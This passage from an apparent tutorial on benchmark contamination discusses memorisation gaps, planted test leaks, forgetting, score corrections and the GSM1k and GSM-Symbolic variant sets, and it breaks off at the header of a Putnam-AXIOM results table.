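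It is less clear what the model learned. Xie and colleagues raise the possibility that the models use shortcut rules that work for only some puzzles. They also fitted a simple classifier to Llama3-8B's internal activations to see whether it could separate 200 true statements about a puzzle from 200 false ones. The classifier's accuracy was almost perfect in the middle layers of the fine-tuned copies, but usually below 90% for the original model. The near-perfect figure is weak evidence on its own, because they scored the classifier on the examples used to fit it, and each example has thousands of activation values. The improvement over the original model is more informative.

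The copies seem to have recalled some puzzles and worked out others, with no simple rule for which. For copies trained on answers alone, a classifier using features such as a puzzle's words and length could tell which of two puzzles was solved consistently and which inconsistently about 63% of the time, where chance is 50%. Using Llama3-8B's internal activity raised this to 70%.

Later work also tests models on these puzzles. *Logic-RL* (2025) used LiMem to compare reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers. Fine-tuning raised LiMem quickly but improved accuracy on unseen puzzles only slightly. Reinforcement learning improved that accuracy more, with little increase in LiMem and sometimes a decrease. This supports the expectation that a leak through reinforcement learning leaves a smaller gap, at least for logic puzzles. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*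 (2026) uses the same puzzles because they are unlikely to be in pretraining data and their difficulty is easy to control.

### Training on wrong answers

If a copy trains only on wrong answers and still improves, recall of those answers can't be the reason. Xie and colleagues tried this by picking a random number from 1 to N for each puzzle with N people and switching that many people's identities in the training answer, so that every complete answer was wrong.

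Llama3-8B still improved on unseen puzzles, gradually and over many training passes. GPT-4o-mini, trained on five-person puzzles, did not improve, and it became worse at smaller puzzles. It did improve when at most half of the training answers were wrong.

Xie and colleagues suggest that Llama3-8B learned from the identities that remained correct. But if a corrupted answer is equally likely to have any number of wrong identities from 1 to 5, it has three on average, so 60% of the identities are wrong when every answer is corrupted. A model that learned them well should do worse than chance, which makes the explanation doubtful. When only half of the answers are corrupted, 30% of the identities are wrong, so the training data favour the correct solution. GPT-4o-mini's results fit this pattern.

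Llama3-8B probably gained from learning the answer format rather than from the labels. The experiment used a base model that solved almost no puzzles before fine-tuning. The grader requires a conclusion that lists everyone's identity, and the model could learn that format even from wrong answers. GPT-4o-mini already followed instructions well, so it had less to gain from learning the format, and the errors could hurt its performance more. The experiment can't confirm this explanation, but counting how many of the original model's answers the grader could read would be an easy test.

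GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on unseen puzzles still rose when it trained on correct answers with one wrong reasoning step, or with the steps in random order, though more slowly than when it trained on sound reasoning.

### Practice for the test without the test questions

A model can learn a benchmark's format and the method for answering its questions even if none of them leaked into its training data. Developers often include question-and-answer data in pretraining, or choose training data by how well trial models score on benchmarks. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They consider it acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but show that it distorts comparisons between models.

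They compared 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion weights, divided into those trained before and after November 2023. Larger training runs give better models, so they had to allow for computing power. They fitted the equation

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N + r

where C is the computing power used in pretraining, c is the point at which models begin to do better than chance, r is the accuracy of random guessing, and N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one. The number θ is then the average lead of newer models over older ones trained with the same computing power.

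Next, they trained every model on the same practice questions and fitted the equation again. The practice set for MMLU was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and the set for GSM8K was about 600,000 mathematics problems. The models went through each set three times.

| Benchmark | Lead of newer models before practice | Lead after practice |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
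| GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |

Neither of the remaining leads is statistically significant. The older models gained far more from the practice, which suggests that the newer ones had already had plenty of it. The researchers also recreated the lead by giving practice to only some of the older models, which produced leads of 8.6 and 22.3 points. Giving both groups further practice reduced these to 0.6 points.

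Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found a lead for newer models that memorised test questions would not explain. Evaluators usually score ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag by comparing how probable a model finds each possible answer, without listing the options. Newer models had no significant lead under this method, but they led by about 12 and 11 points when the researchers presented the same questions as multiple-choice tests with listed options. Because the questions were identical, the lead came from skill with the format. On MMLU, newer models' lead disappeared when the options were not listed.

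Training on leaked test items helps a model mainly with those items and similar ones, so it can produce a memorisation gap. Practice on the task helps with the whole benchmark, including new questions, so it raises the score without producing a gap. The exception is when the variant of the benchmark changes the format. For example, if the original lists four options and the variant asks for a free answer, a model with a lot of multiple-choice practice may show a gap even though it has never seen a test question.

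The models in this comparison date from 2024 or earlier, but researchers have since applied the approach to more benchmarks. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) gave 61 models the same preparation for each of 24 benchmarks and found that the model rankings agreed better across benchmarks.

The result depends on the practice material. When Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned a small model, its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on which reasoning dataset supplied the 1,000 examples. They therefore replaced the practice set with reinforcement learning on the benchmark itself. The model first trains on one question with its answer. It then trains on the remaining questions without answers and is rewarded for attempts that agree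 with the majority of its own attempts.

Before this treatment, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B tuned for reasoning scored an average of 27 points higher than the base model, though the scores came mostly from the developers' own papers. Afterwards, the lead almost disappeared, although a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning stayed ahead. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains reflect familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning.

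Some of the recovery that Wang and Heckel saw in the base model may be recall. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* found that the same model had memorised answers to MATH-500, and that reinforcement learning could bring them out even with uninformative rewards. Wang and Heckel trained on half of the questions and tested on the other half, with nearly equal results. But if the whole benchmark leaked during pretraining, the model would have memorised answers to both halves, and this check couldn't detect them. However, they report a similar pattern for Llama models, to which the evidence about Qwen doesn't apply.

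Giving contaminated and clean models the same fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove the advantage from contamination. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026), models trained on five copies of a test set during pretraining had an advantage that faded as pretraining continued, but fine-tuning on the task restored part of it. *Contamination Means Overestimation?* (2025) found the opposite in older code models such as GPT-2, where extensive fine-tuning removed the advantage and it remained visible only after brief fine-tuning. The number of test copies in the training data also matters. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), fine-tuning on MATH's official practice problems lowered the loss on the test problems for models trained on fewer than ten copies of the test, and raised it for models trained on more.

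### Separating recall from general learning

A held-out half makes it possible to measure what the gap leaves out. The experimenter splits the originals at random, trains on one half, and scores the model on three sets before and after training: the trained originals (O), their variants (V) and the held-out originals (H). With 0 for the clean model and 1 for the contaminated copy:

general learning = H₁ − H₀

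recall = (O₁ − O₀) − (H₁ − H₀)

recall that carries over to the variants = (V₁ − V₀) − (H₁ − H₀)

The added gap is the second quantity minus the third. Here are two invented copies whose clean models scored 40% on all three sets:

| | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained originals | 70% | 90% |
| Variants of the trained originals | 40% | 60% |
| Held-out originals | 40% | 50% |
| **Memorisation gap** | **30 points** | **30 points** |
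| General learning | 0 points | 10 points |
| Recall | 30 points | 40 points |
| Recall that carries over to the variants | 0 points | 10 points |

Both copies have a gap of 30 points. For copy A, that is the whole effect of the training. Copy B's score on the trained originals rose by 50 points, and the gap leaves out 20 of them, of which 10 came from general learning and 10 from recall that also works on the variants. Without the held-out half, an evaluator would see copy B improve by 20 points on the variants but could not tell why. The same uncertainty applies to the 21 points in the Putnam experiment.

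The copies differ even more in how much they memorised. Copy A could solve 40% of the trained questions without memory and recalled half of the rest. Copy B could solve 50% without memory and recalled 80% of the rest.

The calculation assumes that general learning helps equally with all three sets. The experimenter can check this with variants of the held-out half. If accuracy on them also rises by 10 points, general learning did not depend on the published wording. The experimenter also needs enough questions. If each half has 100 questions and the scores are treated as independent, copy B's 10-point gain from general learning has a margin of error of about 14 points. With 660 questions, as in half of GSM8K, the margin is about 5 points. Comparing the clean model and the copy question by question would usually narrow the margin.

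The same calculation gives very different results for the copies of Olmo 3 that Spiesberger and colleagues trained on the exact questions from half of each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Rise on the trained half | General learning | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (stories) | 21.9 points | 21.3 points | 0.6 points |
| ZebraLogic (puzzles) | 11.5 points | 6.5 points | 5.0 points |
| MBPP (Python tasks) | 16.6 points | 2.4 points | 14.2 points |

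On MuSR, an evaluator who relied on recall to detect the leak would have found almost no evidence of it. This is partly because Olmo 3 could learn from the reasoning Claude Opus 4.5 had written for each question, as well as from the answers. The ZebraLogic figures are less reliable because Olmo 3's original training data already contained many of the held-out questions.

Spiesberger and colleagues also tested each copy of the model on a related benchmark, because held-out questions from the same benchmark can't show how far the general learning extends. Training on reworded MBPP tasks raised accuracy on HumanEval, another set of Python tasks, from 55% to 67%, so that copy had become better at short programs in general. Training on verbatim MBPP tasks did not raise HumanEval accuracy. After training on MuSR, accuracy on True Detective, a set of mystery stories, stayed at about 28%. That is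 close to the 24% expected from guessing, and a real improvement could easily go undetected on a benchmark this hard for the model.

At the other extreme, memorisation can grow with no general learning at all. Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, added 50 questions from each of five benchmarks to the training data of six models and held out 950. They trained each model several times with the loss

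(1 − α) × ordinary loss + α × sharpened loss

The sharpened loss penalises a model more heavily for giving a low probability to the next token of its training text. As α went from 0 to 1, accuracy on the 50 questions rose by about 3 to 38 points for every model and benchmark, while accuracy on the held-out questions hardly changed. The models had already trained on the 50 questions even at α = 0, so the experiment shows only that stronger memorisation taught them nothing general. Fifty questions also offer much less variety to learn a method from than the 10,000 puzzles that raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from almost zero to 52%.

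Contamination detectors can also fail to distinguish memorised answers from familiarity with the benchmark. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a detector that gave a fine-tuned model high contamination scores even on MMLU questions the model had not seen. An experimenter who calibrates a detector on contaminated copies of the model should therefore also run it on the held-out half of the questions. If it flags both halves equally, it is responding to familiarity with the benchmark and can't identify which questions leaked.

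## Whether fine-tuning stands in for a leak during pretraining

A contaminated copy is trained on the test questions several times at the end of its training, with little other text mixed in. In Sun and colleagues' mild recipe, about one training example in six was a GSM8K question. A real leak during pretraining may expose the model to the questions far less. The MATH test set and its solutions contain about 1.4 million tokens. If one copy was included in a training run of 15 trillion tokens, the size that Bordt and colleagues give for Llama 3 70B, it would make up about one token in ten million. The model might then train on trillions of tokens of other text before its release.

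A model that sees the leaked questions fewer times should remember them less well and show a smaller gap. An early leak should matter less than a late one, because later training overwrites part of what the model stored. A larger model should need fewer copies to memorise a question, but it also solves more questions without having memorised them, which leaves less room for a gap.

Several groups have tested these expectations by planting test questions in pretraining data. Most compared performance on the planted questions with performance on held-out ones from the same benchmark, and the difference measures recall. The memorisation gap is usually smaller, because some recall carries over to the variants.

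### Dose, model size and the amount of other text

Bordt and colleagues trained models with 124 million to 1.6 billion weights from scratch and scattered questions from seven benchmarks through the training text. The table shows results for models trained on 20 tokens per weight, a rule of thumb named after the Chinchilla model.

| Weights | Held-out questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
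|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42% | 48% | 57% | 96% |
| 774 million | 49% | 65% | 81% | 96% |
| 1.6 billion | 52% | 68% | 82% | 95% |

When every model trained on the same 7 billion tokens, four copies of the benchmark questions added 5 points for the smallest model and 20 for the largest. More training text reduced the gain. With 12 copies, the smallest model gained 18 points when it trained on twice the Chinchilla amount of text, but had no measurable advantage at 15 times that amount. Developers now build larger models than these and train them on far more text per weight, so the size would increase the gain from a leak while the extra text would reduce it.

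### The Hubble models

In *HUBBLE*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment at a larger scale. They trained pairs of models with 1 or 8 billion weights on 100 or 500 billion tokens. One model in each pair was trained on ordinary web text, and the other on the same text with planted material, including test questions. They randomly assigned each question to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, so planted and held-out questions should be equally hard on average. The planted material made up only 0.08% of the smaller training set and 0.016% of the larger one.

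In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on PopQA (questions about facts), HellaSwag and PIQA (physical common sense). The same number of copies had less effect in the models trained on 500 billion tokens, and the larger models needed fewer copies than the smaller ones to improve.

The models mostly did not improve on questions they had not seen. Their accuracy on unseen questions rose slightly on PopQA and in some HellaSwag settings, and fell on WinoGrande. Fine-tuning, by contrast, can make a model much better at unseen questions, as it did with the Knights and Knaves puzzles. Wei and colleagues suggest that a handful of test questions in pretraining is not enough to teach the task. If so, a fine-tuned copy can learn general skills that a model would not learn from a light leak.

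A held-out set can easily mislead. On ELLie, a test of sentences with omitted words, the clean models scored almost zero, but the contaminated ones scored above 50% even on questions with no planted copies. Many of these questions shared their first sentence with a planted one.

WinoGrande questions come in pairs that differ by a word or two and have opposite answers. In an invented example, "The lamp did not fit under the shelf because the ___ was too tall" has the answer "lamp", and the same sentence ending in "too low" has the answer "shelf". Wei and colleagues planted only one question from each pair. The models then did worse on the other question than on questions unrelated to anything planted, presumably because they repeated the answer they had memorised for the first.

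As with the altered images, the gap on such variants overstates how much the leak inflated the published score, because part of the gap comes from lower scores on the variants.

The format of the leak mattered as well. The researchers planted some WinoGrande questions as completed sentences and others as multiple-choice questions. The models did worse on planted questions tested in the other format than on unseen questions. For questions planted as multiple choice and tested as sentences, accuracy fell as the number of copies rose. Experimenters who fine-tune a model usually match the training format to the test, which makes the effect of a leak easiest to detect, but web pages that discuss a benchmark may present its questions in a different format.

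Rewording also blocked the benefit on MMLU, where models trained on 100 billion tokens that included paraphrases of the questions scored no better than chance on the originals. Yang and colleagues had found that fine-tuning Llama 2 on rewritten questions did raise its scores on the originals. The difference may come partly from the models' starting ability, since the clean 8-billion-weight Hubble model scored only 28% on MMLU after 100 billion tokens, barely above guessing. The contaminated models could learn from paraphrases in other cases. After training on reworded biographies of fictional people, the larger model picked out a missing detail 89% of the time when given the rest of the biography.

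### Leaked solutions to competition problems

In most of the Hubble tests, a model chooses between given options. In the MATH experiment by Schaeffer and colleagues, the models had to write out an answer, and it took many more copies of the test set to raise their accuracy. Ten copies made almost no difference, and accuracy jumped only at around 100.

The largest model trained on about 6.9 billion tokens, so 100 copies made up 2% of its training text. In a run of 15 trillion tokens, 2% would be more than 200,000 copies. The level of contamination in this experiment is therefore much closer to fine-tuning than to an accidental leak. This calculation doesn't predict how many copies a large model would need to memorise the text, because larger models memorise faster and the number of copies may matter as well as their share.

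The loss reacted much earlier than the answers did. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the loss on the test solutions with the equation

loss = E + K × C^(−α)

where C is the computing power used in training and E is the level that the loss would approach with unlimited computing power. They estimated E at 3.594 with no copies and 0.035 with 316. With a single copy, almost every model already had a lower loss than 3.594. On this estimate, one copy did more for the loss than any amount of clean training could, though the estimate extrapolates from five small models.

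A model can recite a long solution only if its loss per token is very close to zero, so a light leak can lower the loss without creating a gap in accuracy.

Schaeffer and colleagues also kept the number of copies of the test fixed and trained on up to 16 times as much text. The extra text lowered the loss on the test for clean models and raised it for heavily contaminated ones. The number of copies at which extra text began to raise the loss fell from 32 for the smallest model to one for a model with 93 million weights. They conclude that larger models lose the advantage of a leak more readily. However, the larger models also started with more text, so each copy was a smaller share of their training data even before any was added.

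Fine-tuning on MATH's practice problems raised the test loss of the heavily contaminated models, but it lowered the loss on problems with new numbers in 14 of 17 cases. The models got better at this kind of problem while forgetting the test solutions.

Sampling settings can hide a leak too. Accuracy held steady up to a temperature of about 0.56 and then dropped quickly. At a temperature of 1, models trained on 1,000 copies did no better than clean ones. To explain this, Schaeffer and colleagues note that later tokens in a memorised solution are usually easier to predict than earlier ones. They model the loss at token *t* as

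loss at token *t* = E + A × *t*^(−α)

where E is now the level that the loss approaches late in a solution. If E is close to zero and α is above 1, the loss falls so fast that the model can finish a solution of almost any length. If α is below 1, small risks keep adding up until the model goes wrong. Raising the temperature has roughly the effect of dividing α by it. For example, with E = 0, A = 0.1 and α = 0.8, the chance of reproducing a 1,000-token solution is about 85% at a temperature of 0.5 and 23% at a temperature of 1, if nothing else changes.

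### How fast models forget

In the experiment by Bordt and colleagues, a small model with 124 million weights forgot its planted questions as it trained on fresh text. Every number of copies tested still had an effect after another 2.5 billion tokens, but after 12.5 billion even 144 copies gave no advantage. When the researchers instead repeated the same 100 million tokens, the forgetting stopped before it was complete, so new text seems to be important.

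The same pattern appeared in OLMo-7B when training continued from a partly trained version. Adding four copies of each of four benchmarks to the training data raised accuracy on them by an average of 17 percentage points. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that increase had disappeared. Accuracy on WinoGrande and ARC-Easy was back to its uncontaminated level, while accuracy on HellaSwag and PIQA was still about 2 points too high. A version of OLMo with 5.9 times fewer weights followed almost the same forgetting curve over 5.9 times fewer tokens, which suggests that the amount of text needed for forgetting grows in proportion to model size.

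Part of the explanation is weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. The share of an earlier update that directly survives is the product, over all later steps, of

1 − learning rate × weight decay

With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, each step keeps 99.997% of an earlier update, so only 5% is left after 100,000 steps. In the experiments, models forgot faster than this decay predicts. Bordt and colleagues therefore used it to estimate forgetting in large training runs, and concluded that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. They did not test either model for forgetting, and they had to assume the weight decay for Llama.

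Wei and colleagues confirmed that timing matters by training Hubble models with 1 billion weights, placing all the planted text within one part of the run. When the text fell in the first quarter, the finished model showed no memory of it. When it fell in the last quarter, the model remembered more than if the copies had been spread over the whole run. Bordt and colleagues had found the strongest effect for evenly spread copies, but they only compared questions whose randomly placed copies happened to fall early or late on average. Both studies found the weakest effect for early exposure.

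The effect of a leak during pretraining may seem to fade, then return with later training. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (Kocyigit and Yildirim) tested four models with 0.5 to 4 billion weights, putting five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test sets into the first 2 billion of 25 billion extra pretraining tokens. By the end of this pretraining, the contaminated models had almost no advantage over clean counterparts. After training on the benchmarks' official practice questions, their advantage was above 2 points in nearly every case and reached 4.

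These differences are small. For a model that scores about 60% on GSM8K, the difference between two such scores has a margin of error of almost 4 points if the scores are treated as independent. The evidence comes from the similar results across models and benchmarks rather than from any single comparison.

The gap depended on the kind of further training. After fine-tuning, the contaminated models had an advantage on GSM8K but almost none on GSMPlus, which consists of altered GSM8K questions. After reinforcement learning, they had some advantage on both, so less of the advantage would appear as a memorisation gap. An evaluator who tests only the pretrained model could miss a leak whose effects reappear after later training. If they test only the finished model, the gap they see could depend on which later training the developer chose.

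### Planting a known leak in the real training run

Developers can avoid guessing at these effects by planting a small leak in the training data of the model they are building. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose using such a leak to correct the model's score.

1. Insert a random selection of test questions into the training data, each a known number of times, and keep others out.
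2. After training, measure how familiar the model is with the text of each question. The researchers got their best results with Min-K%++, a refinement of the Min-K% Prob detector.
3. Use the questions from step 1 to fit a curve that turns this measure into *m*, the probability that a question leaked.
4. Estimate *c*, the probability that the model would have answered correctly without a leak. The researchers based this on how confident another model, Qwen3 8B, was in the right answer, and calibrated it on questions known to be clean.
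5. With *y* as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, calculate:

corrected score = average of [*m* × *c* + (1 − *m*) × *y*]

If a question is probably clean, the model's actual result counts. If it probably leaked, the estimate *c* mostly replaces the result. Here is an invented test with four questions:

| Question | Result *y* | Chance of a leak *m* | Chance without a leak *c* | Corrected result |
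|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.46 |
| B | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| C | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| D | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

The raw score is 75% and the corrected score is about 52%. A simpler correction, weighting, uses only *m*. It counts each result in proportion to 1 − *m*, which gives 57% here. Another simpler correction, imputation, uses only *c* and takes its average, which is 50%.

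Wei and colleagues tested the corrections on the Hubble model with 8 billion weights, trained on 500 billion tokens. They used the score of its clean counterpart as the true score. They drew 1,000 test sets of 500 questions, with 30% of the questions leaked. The table shows the root mean square error on MMLU in percentage points.

| Leaked questions | No correction | Weighting | Imputation | Combined |
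|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 1 copy | 1.8 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Random, 16 copies | 6.4 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| Random, 64 or 256 copies | 13.1 | 6.4 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| Easy ones, 64 or 256 copies | 0.5 | 7.5 | 15.5 | 11.2 |
| Hard ones, 64 or 256 copies | 29.2 | 22.3 | 10.5 | 15.4 |

Under heavy random contamination, the uncorrected score was 13.1 points too high. Since only 30% of the questions had leaked, accuracy on those must have risen by about 44 points. The combined correction reduced the error to 1.8 points. When each leaked question appeared only once in training, the correction slightly increased the error. Min-K%++ barely distinguished these questions from clean ones, ranking a leaked one higher only 56% of the time, but the uncorrected error was also small.

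The correction can do harm when easy questions leak, because the model would have answered them correctly anyway. Imputation alone also sometimes works better than the combined method. On PopQA under heavy random contamination, imputation alone reduced an error of 24.0 points to 1.4, while the combined method reduced it to 9.1.

Ten planted questions were enough to calibrate *m*, but calibrating *c* took several hundred clean ones. The planted text does not have to come from the benchmark. When *m* was calibrated on Wikipedia passages, weighting still reduced the error on MMLU from 13.1 points to 5.5. However, the tests covered only exact copies, and the method depends on the planted text resembling the accidental leak. If a developer spreads planted questions over the whole run but the real leak comes in the last week, the calibration may be wrong.

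### Heavy leaks and light ones

Some real leaks do look heavy. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four pretrained models a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing past the answer. It counted another test question as leaked only if a model wrote it out in full with its reference answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base did this for 96% of HumanEval and 80% of GSM8K, once reproducing a spelling mistake from the original. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base did it for 9% and 1%. Recitation as extensive as ERNIE's is hard to explain by a single early copy, but the results don't show how many copies there were or when the model saw them.

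Leaks can also happen late in training. *Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a family of English-French models, reports that late leakage of complete test sets substantially affected the final scores. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on 63 programming tasks whose grading rules are hidden from the model. The model stated a hidden rule while working on 9 of them, compared with 1 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. The researchers see this as a sign of a leak after pretraining.

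A memorisation gap from repeated fine-tuning is best interpreted as the effect of a heavy, late leak in the same format as the test. A light, early leak may leave a gap of only a point or two, or none. There is no fixed factor for converting one gap into the other, because the effect of a given number of copies depends on the model, the amount of other text, the type of question and the training that follows.

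An experimenter who suspects a small leak can simulate it more faithfully by starting from a partly trained model, as Bordt and colleagues did with OLMo. They would mix a few copies of the test into billions of tokens of fresh text, continue training, and then apply the kind of fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that the released model received. A clean counterpart should go through the same steps without the test copies. Repeating this with different numbers of copies would show how large a leak has to be before it can be detected using the variants.

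## Judging a released model by its gap

Evaluators often infer a leak when a released model has a large gap, because deliberately contaminated copies, such as the Putnam one, have large gaps. This inference works only if few uncontaminated models have large gaps, just as diagnosing flu from a fever works only if few people without flu have fevers.

### The false alarm rate

Suppose there are 1,000 released models, and 200 of them trained on a certain benchmark. An evaluator treats any gap above 5 points as a sign of a leak. This rule catches 90% of the models with a leak, but it also flags 30% of the clean ones. (All of these rates are invented.)

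| | Gap above 5 points | Smaller gap or none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the benchmark | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Clean | 240 | 560 | 800 |
| Total | 420 | 580 | 1,000 |

Of the 420 models with a gap, 180 trained on the benchmark:

P(leak | gap) = (0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 43%

Finding a gap raises the probability that a model is contaminated from 20% to 43%, so a model that shows one is still more likely to be clean.

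Even if the rule caught every contaminated model, the probability that a flagged model is contaminated would rise only to 45%. Lowering the false alarm rate to 5% of clean models, with the detection rate unchanged, would raise that probability to 82%. Testing contaminated copies measures only the detection rate. To measure the false alarm rate, an evaluator has to test many models that certainly never saw the benchmark and are good enough to solve a fair share of it, and such models are scarce.

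The detection rate matters more when a model shows no gap. In the example, only 20 of the 580 models without a gap had trained on the benchmark, or about 3%. But real leaks are often lighter than simulated ones, so the rule may catch fewer of them. If it caught only 40%, 120 of the 680 models without a gap would be contaminated, or about 18%, which is close to the 20% the evaluator started with.

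### Other causes of a gap

Clean models can show a gap for several reasons.

| Cause | How it produces a gap | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Harder numbers | The variants contain longer numbers, so the model makes more slips in arithmetic. | Compare the sizes of the numbers in the two sets. |
| Faulty variants | The answer key is wrong, or the new question is ambiguous. | Have people solve a sample without seeing the key. |
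| Sensitivity to wording | The model handles some phrasings or prompts better than others, whether or not it has seen the question. | Repeat the test with other prompts and several rewordings. |
| Chance | The model happens to do well on these originals or badly on these variants. | Compute a paired margin of error and allow for the number of models tested. |

Choosing the best of many trial models by benchmark score also produces a gap. GSM1k and GSM-Symbolic, two well-known sets of arithmetic variants, show how hard it can be to tell these causes from memorisation.

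### GSM1k

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, with no help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve and wrote a new one with that number of steps. Other people then solved the new problems without seeing the answers, and the researchers discarded any problem on which the two answers differed. They also discarded some problems with large answers, because the new answers tended to be slightly larger than those in GSM8K.

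They checked in three ways whether GSM1k matched GSM8K. Nineteen people tried to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five and succeeded 21.8% of the time, where chance is 20%. Fourteen people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes, and 4.36 GSM1k problems. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data are older than GSM8K, did about equally well on both sets.

The first check is convincing, but the other two are weaker. If the published standard deviations describe the spread among the 14 people, the difference of 0.29 problems has a margin of error of about 0.8, so GSM1k could still be somewhat harder. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B are so poor at arithmetic that their scores would differ little even if one set were harder.

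Some of the models tested in 2024 scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k at almost every size, while the GPT, Gemini and Claude models showed little or no gap. For a model that scores 80% on both sets, the gap has a margin of error of about 3 points, so chance can't explain an 8-point gap, but it could explain many of the smaller ones.

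Zhang and colleagues also looked for a sign of memorisation that didn't depend on the scores, by measuring the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have a larger gap, with a rank correlation of 0.6 (r² = 0.36). This supports the idea that some of the models had memorised part of the test. But practice on similar problems could also make the text more probable, and five models clearly didn't fit the pattern. Zhang and colleagues concluded that contamination was probably not the full explanation.

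Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap. It seems unlikely that the company filtered this model's training data more carefully than the others'. Zhang and colleagues therefore lean towards thinking that a strong enough model can solve new problems even if it has seen the old ones. If they are right, the small gaps of the best models are poor evidence that their training data were clean. A model with a large gap can still solve new problems. Phi-2 did 6 points worse on GSM1k but solved more than half of its problems, about as many as a Llama 2 model with over 25 times as many weights.

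*Excess Separability* (2026) lists three explanations that fit the GSM1k gaps as well as memorisation does. The two sets may differ despite the matching, GSM1k may be harder in some unmeasured way, or the models may have adapted to GSM8K's style. Scores alone can't separate these explanations. The paper proposes an easy first check of whether superficial features can predict which set a problem comes from. If they do no better than chance, the matching worked, at least for those features.

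### GSM-Symbolic

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and made 50 variants of each by changing names and numbers. Nearly all of the 25 models they tested did worse on the variants. The researchers argued that the models were matching patterns instead of reasoning, but others have read the same kind of drop as a sign of contamination.

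Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the models whose weights are public. They fitted this equation to each model's answers:

log-odds of a right answer = template difficulty + v × variant + g × digit load

Here "variant" is 1 for a variant and 0 for an original, so v measures the drop. Each template has its own difficulty, because a question and its 50 variants tend to be easy or hard together. The digit load is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in the question. The baker question with 14 trays, 12 rolls and 95 sales has a digit load of 1.15 + 1.08 + 1.98, or about 4.2. The parametrised variant with 17, 11 and 120 has a digit load of about 4.35. Adding a digit to each of the three numbers would raise the load by about 3.

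Only eight of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change when the equation left out the digit load. The variants contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported otherwise. When Długosz and colleagues added the digit load to the equation, the change was no longer significant in four of those eight models.

They also gave those eight models four other prompts. Two reworded the worked examples that came before each question, and two asked for a short Python program, which leaves the arithmetic to the computer. For five of the models, the variants made no significant difference under any of the four prompts. This shows that the result was sensitive to the prompt, but it doesn't rule out a leak, because memory of the originals could also depend on the prompt.

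The new analysis doesn't show that the other 12 models had no gap. With only 100 original questions, a real drop of 2 or 3 points could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The fact that almost every model did worse isn't strong evidence of memorisation either, because they all answered the same questions. If the original numbers happened to be easier to work with, every model would benefit. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, an earlier ICLR Blogposts tutorial, also used GSM-Symbolic to show why such comparisons need more careful statistics.

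The most dramatic result in the original paper came from a different kind of variant, which added an irrelevant remark to each question. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (March 2026) repeated this test with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Mirzadeh and colleagues never published their questions with remarks, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new remarks for 945 questions. The models' accuracy again fell sharply.

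GPT-5.5 then judged whether each remark was truly irrelevant, and only 117 of the 945 passed. One that failed said that a player's three-point baskets were found on review to be worth two. A sensible reader would change the total, but the answer key kept the old one. On the 117 questions that passed, the models did at most 2 points worse than without a remark, and no difference was statistically distinguishable from zero.

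The filtering may remove questions that are hard but fair, because the language model doing the judging may be confused by the same remarks as the models under test. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 disagreed about many remarks and kept different shares (12% and 36%), but the drop disappeared with either judge. At least for these new questions, ambiguity explains most of the effect.

Arithmetic at this level is now so easy for the best models of 2026 that their gaps reveal little about leaks, because a model that gets 97% of the variants right can have a gap of at most 3 points.

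### The released models in Putnam-AXIOM

The Putnam problems are harder and so leave more room for a gap. Besides their fine-tuned copy, Gulati and colleagues scored 21 released models on the 100 originals and their variations. The models date from 2024 and early 2025. A table in the appendix gives the average over five trials, and these are some of the rows:

| Model | Originals | Variants | Gap |
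|---|---|---|---|
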